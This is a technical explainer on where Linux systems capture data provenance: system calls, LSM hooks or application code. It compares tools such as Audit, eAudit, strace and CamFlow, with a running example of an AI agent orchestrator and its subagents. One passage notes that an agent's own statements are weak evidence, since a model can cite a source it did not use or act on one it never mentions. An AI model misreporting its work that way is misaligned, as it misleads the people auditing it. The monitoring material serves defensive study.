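# Choosing where to capture provenance: kernel hooks, system calls or application instrumentation

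## What provenance records and where it can be captured

Provenance is the history of a thing: where it came from, who handled it and what they did to it. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) traces the word to the art world, where it meant the papers that document a work's origin and successive owners. In computing it means much the same for data. A spreadsheet's provenance would include the program that wrote it, the files that program had read, the user account it ran under and the process that started it. Investigators use such records to trace a damaged system back to the break-in, scientists use them to find out why an old result won't reproduce, and companies use them to show a regulator where personal data went.

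Provenance is usually represented as a provenance graph, whose nodes are processes, files, network sockets and users. Each edge shows that one of them acted on, started or drew data from another. An analyst can follow the edges backwards from a suspicious file to its causes, or forwards from a malicious program to everything it touched. Interest has grown quickly. In *SoK*, a survey of system auditing research, Inam, Chen and colleagues (2023) counted as many papers at the main conferences in 2018 alone as in 2004 to 2014 combined.

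The capture layer is the place in the software stack where a system records provenance. Linux offers three obvious candidates. Developers can add recording code to applications and libraries. A monitor can record system calls, the requests programs make to the kernel. Or it can use the security hooks inside the kernel, the points where the Linux Security Modules framework (LSM) calls code that may allow or deny an operation. The choice largely determines which questions people can later use the provenance graph to answer. The choice is harder when the program is an AI agent, because several agents can share one process and the operating system has no concept of an agent.

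### The PROV vocabulary

Most provenance researchers start from the data model in the W3C standard *PROV-DM* (2013), which has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a web page, a car or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses, changes or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity's existence or for what another agent does.

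Say that Dana runs a Python script and the script writes a file, report.csv. The file is an entity, the run of the script is an activity and Dana is an agent. Two relations connect the three nodes:

```
wasGeneratedBy(report.csv, script_run)
wasAssociatedWith(script_run, dana)
```

Both relations point from an effect back to its cause. If the script had also read an input file, a third relation, `used`, would point from the script's activity to that file.

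The definition of an entity requires "fixed aspects", and every write changes a file, so report.csv before a write and report.csv after it are strictly two entities. A collector that treats them as one ends up with loops in its provenance graph. *Issues in Automatic Provenance Collection* (Braun, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of process P, which reads file *a* and writes file *b*, and process Q, which reads *b* and writes *a*. With one node per file, each file descends from the other, and examining P or Q alone would not reveal the problem. CamFlow, the LSM-based collector that Pasquier and colleagues built, avoids such loops by adding a new node for an object whenever information flows into it.

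PROV also distinguishes use from derivation. A run can read one file and write another without the second being derived from the first; W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a paint and never puts it on the canvas. A collector that records only reads and writes has to infer derivation, and a conservative one links each output to everything the process had read by then. Over a long run, this produces a mass of false links, known as dependence explosion.

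Two more relations will matter for AI agents. The wasStartedBy relation can name a trigger, the entity that set an activity off, and a starter, the activity that generated the trigger. An instruction in a message fits the trigger role quite well. The actedOnBehalfOf relation links an agent to another agent that delegated the work and keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

In PROV, "agent" is a role that a person, a company or any running software, such as a grammar checker, can fill, so the term does not mean "AI agent". In CamFlow's graphs the PROV agents are users and groups, and a process that hosts an AI agent appears as an activity. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AI agents as a subclass of PROV agents, with tool runs and model calls as activities and with prompts and responses as entities. Both are legitimate uses of PROV, but anyone who merges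 two such graphs without checking will find the same AI agent twice under different types. "Agent instance" is a safer term for a running AI agent with its own task and context, because it implies nothing about the PROV type.

### Process, fork, exec and eBPF

A process is a running program together with the memory, open files and identity that the kernel keeps for it. The kernel checks access against that identity, so nearly every kernel-level record includes a process number. A program can have many jobs under way at once within a single process. Some programs use threads, which the kernel schedules and numbers. Others use asynchronous tasks, which exist only in the program's own data structures, so the kernel has no number to log for them.

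The fork system call creates a process by making a near copy of the caller. (On current Linux, the fork library function usually uses a more general system call, clone.) The copy, or child, gets a new process number and inherits the parent's open files, and the kernel keeps the link between parent and child.

Exec replaces the program running in a process with another program from disk and keeps the same process number. A shell typically runs a command by forking a child process, which then execs the command. A log must record both calls to show which program each process ran and which process created it.

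eBPF is a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel without changing the kernel itself. Before loading such a program, the kernel checks that it will finish and will touch only permitted memory. From then on the kernel runs it each time a chosen event occurs, such as entry to a system call or a call to an LSM hook, and the program can copy details of the event into a buffer for an ordinary process to read. So eBPF isn't a capture layer in its own right. A product description that mentions only eBPF leaves out where the programs attach, which is the thing one needs to know.

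### One file open, from top to bottom

Suppose a sales program contains a function, `summarise_sales`, that needs to read report.csv. The purpose of the read is clear at this point because the function's variables hold the user's request, the customer's name and the intended use of the figures.

The function then makes a library call, passing the path as text to the language's own `open` function, which calls the C library. The library receives the path and the mode (read or write), but not the reason for opening the file. With some effort, it could also identify the line of code that made the call.

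The next capture point is the system-call entry, where the processor switches into kernel mode with a call number and a few arguments, one of which is the memory address of the path text. A monitor here can record the process, the time and the path, but the path is still only text. "report.csv" can't be resolved without the process's current directory, and it may be a symbolic link to something else. Worse, the text is still in the program's own memory, where another thread can change it after the monitor reads it and before the kernel does. *Linux Security Module Framework* (2002) cites such races as a reason not to put access control at the system-call boundary.

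The kernel now resolves the path to an inode, the structure that represents the file itself. According to *Overview of the Linux Virtual File System* (Gooch, 1999), it searches its cache of directory entries for the name and creates entries for any parts of the path missing from the cache. One inode can have several names, so a log of paths may show two files where there is only one.

When a program opens a file, the kernel finds the inode, checks for errors, applies the ordinary owner-and-permission rules, and only then calls the LSM hook, according to *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002). The hook's code receives the object that the kernel is about to access, not the text that the program supplied, which avoids the race over the path. It can record which process is about to perform which operation on which inode. If the file doesn't exist, or the permission rules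 already forbid the access, the kernel usually returns an error without calling the hook.

If all the checks pass, the program gets back a file descriptor, a small number that refers to a file structure inside the kernel. Later reads use this number instead of the path. At the lower level where the kernel communicates with the storage device, the file's name is no longer available either.

### Completeness and semantic richness

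Completeness and semantic richness are useful for comparing capture layers. Completeness is the share of relevant events that a layer observes and records. Semantic richness is how much a record shows about what an event meant to the program or agent that caused it.

Capturing the file open involves a trade-off between detail and coverage. A log line in `summarise_sales` can include the customer and the question behind the read, but it covers only that function. It misses other opens of the same file, which may come from a compiled extension in the same program or from someone using a text editor. All three opens reach the LSM hook in the same form, as a process, an operation and an inode, so one hook can catch them all. They share that form only because the details specific to each, such as the customer and the question, have been lost by then.

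Inam and colleagues found this pattern when they graded capture levels across the literature. They rated kernel security hooks as having complete mediation, meaning that every relevant access has to pass through them, but low semantic insight. They rated application-level capture as having incomplete mediation but high insight. For system calls, they found no evidence to settle whether mediation is complete, and they rated insight low. These grades are the surveyors' judgements of published systems rather than measurements, but they fit the file-open example.

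Capturing provenance deeper in the system doesn't always record more. An attempt to open a forbidden file makes a system call but usually fails before it reaches the hook, so a system-call log can contain probing that a hook-based log lacks. Both methods miss data exchanged through shared memory, because once two processes share a region they use ordinary processor instructions and make no system call. Pasquier and colleagues can only assume that data flowed through the region whenever one of the processes sent or received anything. The choice of where to capture also depends on which events are relevant. The kernel is a very good place to record file accesses, but it can't record one function passing a table to another in the same program.

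### Observed and disclosed provenance

Provenance records also differ in who supplies them. Braun and colleagues call provenance "observed" when a system infers it from outside by monitoring what programs do, and "disclosed" when users or applications report it themselves.

The Provenance-Aware Storage System (PASS), a prototype, was an observer. It ran inside Linux and recorded each process's executable, libraries, environment and command line, then the files it read, and attached all of this to whatever the process wrote. Developers didn't have to modify their applications, and capture didn't depend on applications reporting what they did. But an observer doesn't know what an operation is for, so it has to keep everything that might belong to a file's history, and some of what it keeps will be false. An application that discloses its own provenance can state exactly which analysis turned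 which input into which result, but this only helps people who work entirely within such applications.

Braun and colleagues use GenePattern, a biology workbench that records its own analyses, to show why one would want both types. If the same analysis gives different results in two successive weeks, GenePattern has a record of the exact transformation but not reliably of the underlying maths library's version, which PASS does record. If a researcher "fixed" an input file by hand outside the workbench, no GenePattern query would reveal the change. Braun and colleagues admit that the border between the two types is blurry, since a workflow engine observes the steps it runs but relies on a description that somebody disclosed to it.

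With AI agents, disclosed provenance includes both a program's log entries about itself, such as "started subagent A", and a language model's statements about its own work, such as "I took these figures from report.csv". The log entries are much stronger evidence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent provenance, ranks three kinds of link. The strongest are "instrumented" links, which the software around the model records as the model acts. Next are "inferred" links, which a person or another model assigns afterwards. "Declared" links, the agent's own statements, are the weakest, because a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on something it never mentions.

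### A running example

An orchestrator is the program that runs the agent loop, starts subagents and passes messages between them. In this example, an orchestrator runs as process 4100 on a Linux host and calls a language model over the network. When a user asks for a sales summary, it starts subagent A to prepare the figures and subagent B to write them up. Starting a new agent instance is called a spawn. Both subagents are asynchronous tasks inside process 4100, so neither spawn involves a fork or an exec.

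A's model replies with a tool call to run the shell command `python3 build_report.py`. The tool executor, which carries out such calls, is a function in process 4100. It forks process 4101, which execs a shell. The shell forks process 4102, which execs Python, and the script writes report.csv and exits. (Some shells skip the second fork when they have only one command to run, but we assume this one doesn't.) A few minutes later, B calls a tool for reading files. This tool is also a function in process 4100, so process 4100 opens and reads report.csv itself, without creating a new process.

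Somebody who later finds a wrong number in the summary will want to know four things:

1. Who started A and B?
2. Which agent instance caused the write to report.csv?
3. Which agent instance used the file?
4. On what instruction did each instance act?

Each of these questions is easy to confuse with a simpler one. The second question is about an agent instance, so naming process 4102 as the writer of the file does not answer it. Saying that A *caused* the write also makes a claim about what would have happened without A, and Wang and colleagues point out that a log of who produced which message cannot establish that by itself. In PROV, "used" means that an activity began to make use of an entity, so B can have used report.csv without any figure from it reaching the summary. The instruction could be the user's request, the orchestrator's message to a subagent or the text of the tool call,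 and a record that holds one of them may well lack the others.

There are four places where one could record this activity:

- the orchestrator, which starts the instances and passes their messages;
- the model runtime, the service that receives the prompts and runs the language model, including the gateway in front of it;
- the tool executor, which turns a tool call into a command or a function call;
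- the host kernel, which creates the processes and opens the files.

In this example, the orchestrator and the tool executor share process 4100, and the model runtime is on a different machine. Processes 4100, 4101 and 4102 all run on the same kernel.

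## Intercepting system calls

A monitor at the system-call boundary can record a program's request as it enters the kernel, the result as it returns, or both. The three main ways to do this on Linux are ptrace, the Linux Audit subsystem, and eBPF programs attached to tracepoints. They differ most in what happens to the program while the monitor writes its record.

### ptrace and strace

ptrace is a system call that lets one process control another, and it exists mainly for debuggers. The strace command, which lists a program's system calls, uses it like this:

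1. strace starts the program, or attaches to one that is already running.
2. The program makes a system call. The kernel stops the program at the entry and wakes strace.
3. strace reads the call number and arguments, which the program has left in the processor's registers. If an argument is an address, strace fetches the text from the program's memory.
4. strace lets the program go on, and the kernel carries out the call.
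5. The kernel stops the program again at the exit. strace reads the result, writes a line of text to the terminal or a file, and lets the program continue.

Every call therefore stops the program twice, and each stop requires a switch to strace and back. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) rates ptrace as inefficient for this reason. However, there is no queue to overflow, because if a slow disk delays strace, the program waits.

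Users can normally trace programs they start under their own account, although some systems restrict this. Tracing another user's process requires administrator privileges. A process can have only one tracer at a time, so strace can't follow a program that a debugger is already tracing.

### The Linux Audit subsystem

Linux Audit is part of the kernel, and an administrator uses the auditctl command to load rules such as "record every execve". The kernel collects details while it carries out a call and compares them with the rules when the call exits. If a rule matches, the kernel formats a record and queues it for Netlink, a socket-like channel to ordinary programs. A background program, auditd, reads the channel and writes the log file. One call often produces several records (one for the call, others for the paths and the current directory), which a reader must regroup by event number.

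The monitored process doesn't have to wait for another program to inspect each call, as it does under strace, but it does have to wait while the kernel prepares the record. Ma, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Kernel-Supported Cost-Effective Audit Logging for Causality Tracking*, found that matching the rules added fairly little overhead and that most of it came from the Netlink transfer and from auditd's writing. Those two steps dominated because they handled so much data. With rules for 60 provenance-related calls, their server machines produced about 130 GB of log a day on average.

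Setting rules and reading the stream require administrator privileges. The administrator also sets the length of the kernel's queue. When the queue is full, the kernel makes the calling process wait for a limited time, then discards the record if there is still no room. After a discard, it takes no further action, prints a warning or halts the machine, depending on the configuration.

Under load, Audit can slow programs down, lose records, or both. In *eAudit*, Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024) saw it slow two benchmarks several-fold without losing any records, whereas Houssel and colleagues measured heavy losses in a provenance system that reads from it. The program that reads Audit's records can also fall behind. According to the documentation of *go-audit*, an alternative to auditd, the error "no buffer space available" means that the machine is generating data faster than go-audit receives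 it.

### eBPF programs on tracepoints

A tracepoint is a place in the kernel's code that the developers have prepared for monitoring. Linux has tracepoints at the entry and exit of system calls. An unused tracepoint is an instruction that does nothing. When someone attaches an eBPF program, the kernel replaces that instruction with a call to a dispatcher, which copies the system call's arguments into a small record and passes the record to every attached program.

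The eBPF program runs as part of the system call, on the same processor. An ordinary process later reads the eBPF program's buffer and writes the data to disk, so the monitored program is delayed only while the eBPF code runs. By default, only privileged users can load eBPF code.

If the buffer is full, the eBPF program can't wait for space, so the record is lost and the monitored program continues at full speed. By contrast, strace keeps every record but slows the program down. An eBPF monitor's speed should therefore be judged alongside the number of records it dropped.

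Even so, practitioners have been moving towards eBPF. Microsoft switched its Defender security product for Linux from auditd events to an eBPF sensor, citing lower overhead for file events and fewer conflicts with other applications over the system-wide audit rules.

### Turning calls into a graph

A log of system calls is a list that has to be converted into a provenance graph. SPADE, an open-source provenance system from 2012, builds this graph from Linux Audit records. Its guide, *Collecting system wide provenance on Linux with Audit*, describes how an administrator activates a plugin that passes the records to SPADE as they arrive. It also includes commands that let an ordinary user set the audit rules and read the stream, which is convenient but lets that user see everyone's activity.

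In the running example, the shell in process 4101 starts Python, which writes report.csv. A simplified log looks like this, with the process number on the left and the kernel's result on the right:

```
4101  clone(...)                          = 4102
4102  execve("/usr/bin/python3", ...)     = 0
4102  openat("report.csv", for writing)   = 3
4102  write(3, ..., 812 bytes)            = 812
```

SPADE uses the Open Provenance Model, an older relative of PROV whose edges also point from effect to cause. The four calls contribute the following:

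| Call | Contribution to the graph |
|---|---|
| clone | A node for process 4102, with a WasTriggeredBy edge to process 4101 |
| execve | A new node for 4102, now running Python, with a WasTriggeredBy edge to the old one |
| openat | A node for report.csv, and the knowledge that descriptor 3 in process 4102 refers to it |
| write | A WasGeneratedBy edge from report.csv to the Python node |

A read would add a Used edge from the process to the file. Variants of a call share one event type. In SPADE's table of *System calls underlying CDM events*, for example, read, readv, pread and preadv all become the same read event. The table gives two possible events for clone, which can create a thread as well as a process.

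The write record identifies the file only by its descriptor number, 3, and doesn't contain a path. The collector must therefore keep its own copy of each process's descriptor table and update it whenever a program opens, closes or duplicates a descriptor. Suppose the tool executor in process 4100 collects the script's printed output through a pipe, as such tools usually do. Process 4100 creates the pipe and forks. The child makes descriptor 1, the standard output, refer to the pipe and then execs the shell, which forks again. When Python prints, the log records only a write to descriptor 1. A collector that missed any of the earlier steps can't tell that the output went back to the orchestrator.

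In *Minding the Gap*, Kimm, Mishra and Sekar (2026) examined how often this goes wrong in a widely used research dataset from DARPA, the US defence research agency. The records came from Linux Audit through TRACE, a collector built on SPADE. They found 158,850 unidentified files and 11,600 unidentified processes. More than 75% of the files had no operations attached, and about 90% of those were pipes. This dataset was also the most complete they had seen from the DARPA programme.

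The causes are ordinary. A program may have opened a file before capture began, so the log contains reads from a descriptor but not the matching open. Duplicated descriptors are easy to mishandle because several calls can create them. Records can also arrive out of order. After a clone, the child may start running on another processor before the parent's call has returned, in which case the log shows the child's calls before the clone that created it.

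A naive graph can also contain false links. If one user's process writes to a terminal device and another user's process later reads from a device of the same name, the graph shows data flowing between them. Kimm and colleagues counted about 4 billion possible paths through such devices in the dataset.

Their system, Improv, gets the missing facts from the kernel. For each call, an eBPF program computes an identifier for the file, pipe or socket itself, which stays the same however many descriptors refer to it. A helper process looks up missing names in /proc, where Linux publishes information about running processes, and a single counter shared by all processors restores the order. In their tests, this filled nearly all the gaps. However, the lookup only works while the process still exists, and it missed a few very short-lived objects.

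### eAudit

Improv extends eAudit, which Sekar and colleagues built to keep up with heavy loads without losing records. eAudit attaches eBPF programs to the entry and exit tracepoints of the system calls relevant to provenance. Its designers list 80 such calls, while Houssel and colleagues count 81. eAudit's designers avoided LSM hooks because some distributions, including Ubuntu, did not enable eBPF on those hooks by default.

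eAudit keeps its records small. It represents the type of event in one byte and stores small integers in as few bytes as they need. Each record holds only the last three bytes of the time, and eAudit adds a separate record whenever the earlier bytes change, about every 16 milliseconds. In one benchmark, its records averaged 17 bytes, compared with 850 for auditd. Both formats include the arguments of each call but omit the data that a program reads or writes.

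The second economy is in how often eAudit touches the shared buffer. On a 12-core test machine, putting a message in the buffer took about 0.8 microseconds and waking the reader took about 2.9. Doing both for every call would cost 3.7 microseconds, which is too slow for programs that together make millions of calls a second. So each processor collects records in a small private cache, which needs no coordination with the others. By default eAudit moves the cache to the shared buffer after 100 calls and wakes the reader after eight such messages, or 800 calls. The cost per call becomes

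0.8 / 100 + 2.9 / 800 ≈ 0.01 microseconds.

Batching delays the delivery of records. With N processors, p records per message and w messages per wake-up, up to (N + w) × p records can be waiting in memory. On the 12-core machine that is (12 + 8) × 100 = 2,000 records, and an intruder who gained control of the machine at that moment might be able to erase them.

eAudit therefore gives each kind of call a weight, and empties the cache early when the weights in it add up to a threshold. A call such as execve or setuid, which often figures in attacks, reaches the threshold by itself, so its record leaves immediately. Process creation and file renaming count for an eighth of the threshold each, and reads and writes for far less. No record stays in the cache for longer than about 16 milliseconds. Administrators can change the weights. They affect how quickly a record leaves the cache, however,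 and won't save it if the shared buffer is full.

eAudit does not build a graph while it captures. It writes out a compact stream of calls, and a separate program decodes the stream for later analysis. Houssel and colleagues think this is a large part of the reason why it lost nothing in their tests, in which the systems that do build graphs mostly lost a great deal. It also means that the work of resolving descriptors is still to come, and Kimm and colleagues found that eAudit's raw output had gaps of the same kinds as the Audit data. A complete stream of calls isn't yet a complete graph.

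### When ptrace is the only option

Audit and eBPF both require control over the host's kernel, which a customer of a serverless platform doesn't have. The platform runs the customer's code as short functions, each in a container that starts when a request arrives, and other customers' containers may share the same kernel. Houssel and colleagues conclude that ptrace is the only mechanism left on such platforms.

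*Alastor* (Datta, Polinsky and colleagues, 2022) runs strace inside each function's container. When a request arrives, a request handler forks a process to run the function, and strace follows that process and its descendants. Alastor drops failed calls from the trace and turns the rest into a local graph. It bases file edges on the mode in which a program opened a file, so a file opened for writing counts as written even if the program never wrote to it.

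Network addresses alone are not much use on a platform that constantly copies and moves its components, so Alastor also sends the function's web traffic through a proxy that records the requests, and matches each request to a process by its port number. A central service collects the local graphs and keeps them after the containers are gone. This matters because a platform may reuse a container for several requests, and a file left behind by one request can influence the next.

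In a demonstration shop of 13 functions, Alastor increased response times by 13.74% on average. It roughly doubled them for a text-analysis function that read and wrote a lot. This is about what one would expect, since Alastor stops the program twice per system call. Datta and colleagues suggest that it suits functions without heavy file use.

Whoever runs the host has better options than wrapping every container in strace. Engineers at Modal, a company that runs customers' containers, instead collect system-call data when they need it, because the company estimates that storing all of it would take petabytes a day.

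### Requests, results and changing arguments

A record made at the entry to a system call shows only that a program requested an operation, which the kernel may then refuse. Failed attempts are useful to an investigator, but a graph that shows a refused write as a completed one is wrong. Inam and colleagues note that Audit's ability to log failed attempts comes from security certification requirements.

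The exit record also contains the child's process number returned by a clone and the descriptor number returned by an open. Without them, a collector could not connect processes to their children or writes to their files. Houssel and colleagues treat capture at both entry and exit as compulsory for provenance and estimate that it roughly doubles the work per event. Audit already has the result when it writes its record, whereas a tracepoint collector has to attach to both points and match each entry to its exit.

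A system call's logged arguments are less trustworthy than its logged result. A program can change a file name in its own memory between the monitor's read and the kernel's, so the log may show a different file from the one the kernel opened. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 (69%) take at least one argument that points into the program's memory. In 96 of these calls, the argument points to a file name or file handle, and in 8 it points to a network address. Most of the others point to data buffers or option structures, which security monitors rarely record.

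These figures count types of call, so they don't measure how often a log is wrong. An ordinary program has no reason to change a path while it is being opened. The weakness matters when the program is hostile, which is when investigators most need the log. Capturing provenance at an LSM hook largely avoids this race.

### io_uring

io_uring, a Linux interface for programs that do a lot of input and output, breaks the assumption made so far that a program makes one system call per operation. The program writes descriptions of operations into a queue it shares with the kernel, and can submit a whole batch with a single call. In one mode, a kernel thread watches the queue, and the program needs no call to submit work. The program can therefore open a file without an open call appearing in the log, and a monitor that watches only individual calls will miss the operation.

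Linux Audit gained support for io_uring in kernel version 5.16. Audit uses a separate record type and rule list for io_uring operations, so rules for ordinary system calls don't cover them. The kernel also exempts some of these operations from auditing, including plain reads and writes, which a provenance graph needs for its data edges. An administrator who relies on system-call capture should test it with a program that uses io_uring. Recent kernels let the administrator turn io_uring off if nothing on the machine needs it.

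### What system calls reveal in the running example

If capture began before the orchestrator started and nothing was lost, the log shows the whole chain from process 4100 through the shell to Python, including the argument `build_report.py`. It then shows the write to report.csv and the later read by process 4100. The log reliably records which process did what, even if the script keeps no log of its own.

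The log contains no event for the start of subagent A or subagent B, since neither spawn involved a fork or an exec. The later read of report.csv is logged under process 4100, and adding the thread number won't distinguish the subagents if both run on the same thread. An investigator could guess from the timing that B read the file, but the guess becomes less reliable as more subagents run at once.

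Process 4100 is also prone to dependence explosion. By the time B read the file, the process had received the user's request and model replies for both subagents. A conservative graph links everything the process sends afterwards to all of those inputs.

The exec record contains the command line, which is the last step in the chain of instructions. The log doesn't include the user's request or the orchestrator's messages to its subagents. It shows that process 4100 exchanged data with the model runtime, but eAudit and Audit don't record the contents, which encryption would usually make unreadable at the system call layer anyway.

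## Capturing at Linux Security Module hooks

The LSM framework lets developers add access-control systems such as SELinux to the kernel without rewriting its code for each one. The framework supplies the hooks, and each security module attaches its own decision-making functions to the ones it needs. Houssel and colleagues count 265 hooks in Linux 6.14, compared with 407 system calls. A provenance collector can attach to the same hooks and write a record where SELinux would make an access decision.

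### How the framework works

Some hooks run when the kernel allocates or frees an object such as an inode, a socket or a process. Each object's structure has a security field where a module can store its own data (Smalley, Fraser and Vance, *Linux Security Modules: General Security Hooks for Linux*, kernel documentation). SELinux keeps a security label there, and a provenance collector can keep an identifier and a version number. Other hooks run when a process is about to access an object, and the module's function returns zero to allow the operation or an error code to deny it.

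Several modules can be active at once. The kernel keeps a list of functions for each hook and calls them in the order set by the CONFIG_LSM configuration option. The operation fails as soon as one module denies it, so the last module in the list receives only the requests that every other module has allowed.

When process 4100 reads report.csv in the running example, the kernel calls the file_permission hook and passes it the open file's structure. A system-call collector would have to work out which file the descriptor number refers to. The hook can also identify unnamed pipes, because the kernel represents each one as an inode in an internal filesystem. When the Python script prints its output, the hook's record identifies the pipe that leads back to process 4100, even if the collector missed the calls that set it up.

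### Why provenance designers chose it

A reference monitor must check every access (complete mediation), resist tampering and be simple enough to verify. Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues (2012) argued in *Hi-Fi* that provenance capture needs all three properties, because a missing record can break the trail from an intrusion to its effects, and a false one can implicate an innocent program. The LSM developers had already chosen where to place the checks, and other researchers had repeatedly reviewed those choices, so a provenance designer could reuse that work.

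Hooks also cover actions the kernel takes itself, without a system call. Suppose the shell in process 4101 had run build_report.py directly, and the script's first line named Python as its interpreter. The system-call log would show an exec of the script, but not the kernel loading Python. Pohly and colleagues use interpreter loading as their example of an event that system-call capture misses. Similarly, a read submitted through io_uring passes through the file_permission hook even though the program makes no read call.

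### From PASS to CamFlow

Before this approach, the developers of the PASS prototype changed code throughout the kernel. According to Pasquier and colleagues, the second version took more than two years and several dozen person-months, with about a third of the effort spent moving from Linux 2.4 to 2.6. Hi-Fi (2012) used LSM hooks instead. Its successor, Linux Provenance Modules (LPM, 2015), also used provenance to prevent leaks by searching the history of outgoing data for confidential sources before letting it leave the machine. CamFlow followed in 2017.

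Two of CamFlow's developers had worked on PASS and LPM, and had eventually declared both unmaintainable. They compared how much of the existing kernel each system changed:

| System | Linux version | Existing kernel files changed | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS | 2.6.27 | 87 | 5,100 |
| LPM | 2.6.32 | 74 | 2,294 |
| CamFlow | 4.9.5 | 9 | 2,428 |

CamFlow has slightly more lines than LPM, but it touches far fewer files that other kernel developers keep changing. Each of those files could cause a conflict at the next release. When Pasquier and colleagues moved CamFlow from Linux 4.4 to 4.9, they had to change 17 lines of its own code and resolve conflicts in 8. This is good evidence that the design is easier to port, although it comes from CamFlow's own developers and covers only a few months of releases.

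### How CamFlow records a read and a send

Suppose subagent B's tool reads report.csv in process 4100, which then sends the contents to the model runtime. CamFlow records this as follows:

1. The kernel calls the file_permission hook for the read. CamFlow is last in the list of modules, so if SELinux denies the read, CamFlow's function never runs and the graph contains no edge for it.
2. CamFlow finds the provenance data that it has attached to the process and the inode. This includes an identifier and a version number for each.
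3. Data is about to enter the process, so CamFlow creates a new version of the process node and adds an edge from it to the file.
4. The process sends the data, which triggers a socket hook. CamFlow creates a new version of the socket and links it to the process.
5. The kernel puts the data into packets. LSM has a hook for incoming packets but not for outgoing ones, so CamFlow uses a hook in Netfilter, the kernel's packet-filtering framework, to record each packet as a node of its own.
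6. CamFlow writes the records into a buffer in kernel memory. A kernel facility called relayfs presents this buffer as a file, and an ordinary background program reads the file and stores or forwards the records.

Leaving out the packets, and starting the version numbers at 0 for simplicity, the graph looks like this:

```
socket v1 --wasGeneratedBy--> process 4100 v1 --used--> report.csv v0
    |                               |
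wasDerivedFrom                wasInformedBy
    |                               |
    v                               v
socket v0                     process 4100 v0
```

An investigator who starts at the socket and follows the top row reaches the file. Anything the process sent before the read links to version 0 of the process, so the graph doesn't falsely connect it to report.csv. If a reply arrives and the process writes it into the file, CamFlow adds version 2 of the process and version 1 of the file, and the graph still has no loop.

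Creating a version for every incoming flow produces many nodes. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes a later CamFlow design that creates a new version only when an object that has already sent information receives more. A new process that reads ten files before writing anything then needs one node instead of eleven. The later design also builds the graph inside the kernel and publishes the edges into a node before the edges out of it, which avoids much of the reordering that system-call collectors have to do.

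One system call can produce several edges. Opening a file may involve a permission check on each directory in the path, another on the file and then the open itself. CamFlow labels permission checks separately from reads, because permission to read a file doesn't mean any data moved.

If the receiving machine also runs CamFlow, it can match a packet to the sender's record. Both machines compute the packet's identifier from fields that normally stay the same in transit, such as the addresses, ports and sequence number. When routers rewrite addresses, some matches need further analysis. In the running example, the trail from process 4100 would probably end at the packets, because few model providers are likely to share kernel provenance with their customers.

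Hi-Fi initially produced an endless stream of records even on an idle machine. Each time the program that reads the buffer did so, the read triggered a hook, which added another record for the program to read. Hi-Fi was changed to mark this program as "opaque" and ignore its reads, and CamFlow does the same.

None of this identifies subagent B. The 2018 version of CamFlow tracks threads separately, but that doesn't help if both subagents run on one thread. Even if they ran on different threads, they would remain linked, because CamFlow treats a process's memory as shared by all its threads.

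### Shared memory

The hooks run when a process maps a shared memory region but not when it reads or writes the region afterwards. Hi-Fi and other early systems recorded the mapping and left the investigator to work out what information might have passed through the region. CamFlow adds the assumed flows to the graph. It records a flow from the process to the region whenever the process receives information, and a flow from the region to the process whenever the process sends information.

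Suppose processes X and Y share a memory region, X reads a payroll file, and Y then writes to a log. The graph will contain a path from the payroll file through X, the region and Y to the log. That path is correct if X copied the payroll data into the region and Y used it, but false if they use the region only to share a counter. An investigator can't tell which from the graph alone.

Georget, Jaume and colleagues argue in *Information Flow Tracking for Linux Handling Concurrent System Calls and Shared Memory* (2017) that some overestimation is unavoidable, because a tracker has to treat data as flowing continuously from the call that sets up memory sharing to the call that ends it. The tracker must therefore detect when sharing ends to limit false links.

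### Flows without a hook

Early provenance systems relied on previous studies of hook placement, which had checked whether the hooks were adequate for access control. Provenance capture is more demanding because it needs a hook on every kernel path that can move data from one object to another. For example, the recvmmsg system call receives several messages at once. A process that may receive the first message from a socket may usually receive the rest, so an access-control system has little reason to check each one, but a provenance collector needs a record of every message.

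Georget, Jaume and colleagues tested the stronger requirement in *Verifying the Reliability of Operating System-Level Information Flow Control in Linux* (2017). They wrote a plugin for the GCC compiler that starts from an instruction that moves data and searches backwards through the system call's code for a hook. A path that contains a hook is covered. If the search reaches the start of the code without finding one, the plugin collects the conditions along the path and uses a solver to check whether they can all be true together. If they can't, no program can take that path, so it can be ignored. Any other path without a hook is a possible gap.

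Their results for Linux 4.3 included the following:

| System calls | Result |
|---|---|
| read, write and their variants | Covered |
| fork, vfork, clone and execve | Covered |
| splice, which moves data to or from a pipe | No hook for moves from one pipe to another |
| tee, which copies data between pipes | No hook |
| vmsplice, which moves data between a program's memory and a pipe | One uncovered path |
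| sendmmsg and recvmmsg, which handle several messages at once | One uncovered path each |
| mq_timedsend and mq_timedreceive, which use POSIX message queues | No hooks |

The covered rows include everything the running example needs. The uncovered calls are less common in ordinary programs, but a hostile program can choose to use them. The analysis may also have missed some gaps, because Georget and colleagues relied partly on heuristics to find the instructions that move data and did not yet deal properly with mapped files and shared memory.

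CamFlow's developers responded with a kernel patch. Its release for Linux 5.15.4 (CamFlow, 2021) implements the hooks Georget and colleagues proposed, plus some others. The 2018 claim that CamFlow can intercept all flows between kernel objects depends on this patch, so it doesn't apply to a standard kernel. Houssel and colleagues report that a subset of the missing hooks has since reached the standard kernel. They list gaps in pipes, splice, repeated socket messages, memory unmapping and shared-memory detachment, but don't specify which Linux has closed. Anyone who depends on a particular hook can check for it in `include/linux/lsm_hook_defs.h` for their kernel version and test the operation.

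A provenance graph can be wrong even if every path has a hook. Another process can run between the hook and the movement of data, so the order of the records may differ from the order in which the data moved. Hi-Fi's developers met this problem with sockets, where the existing receive hook runs before the process tries to receive a message, possibly before the other process has sent it. They added a hook that runs after the message has arrived. Georget and colleagues proposed a more general solution that treats each flow as lasting for a period and assumes that overlapping flows could have happened in any order. They proved that within their model this misses no flow and adds no more false ones than necessary.

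### CamFlow today

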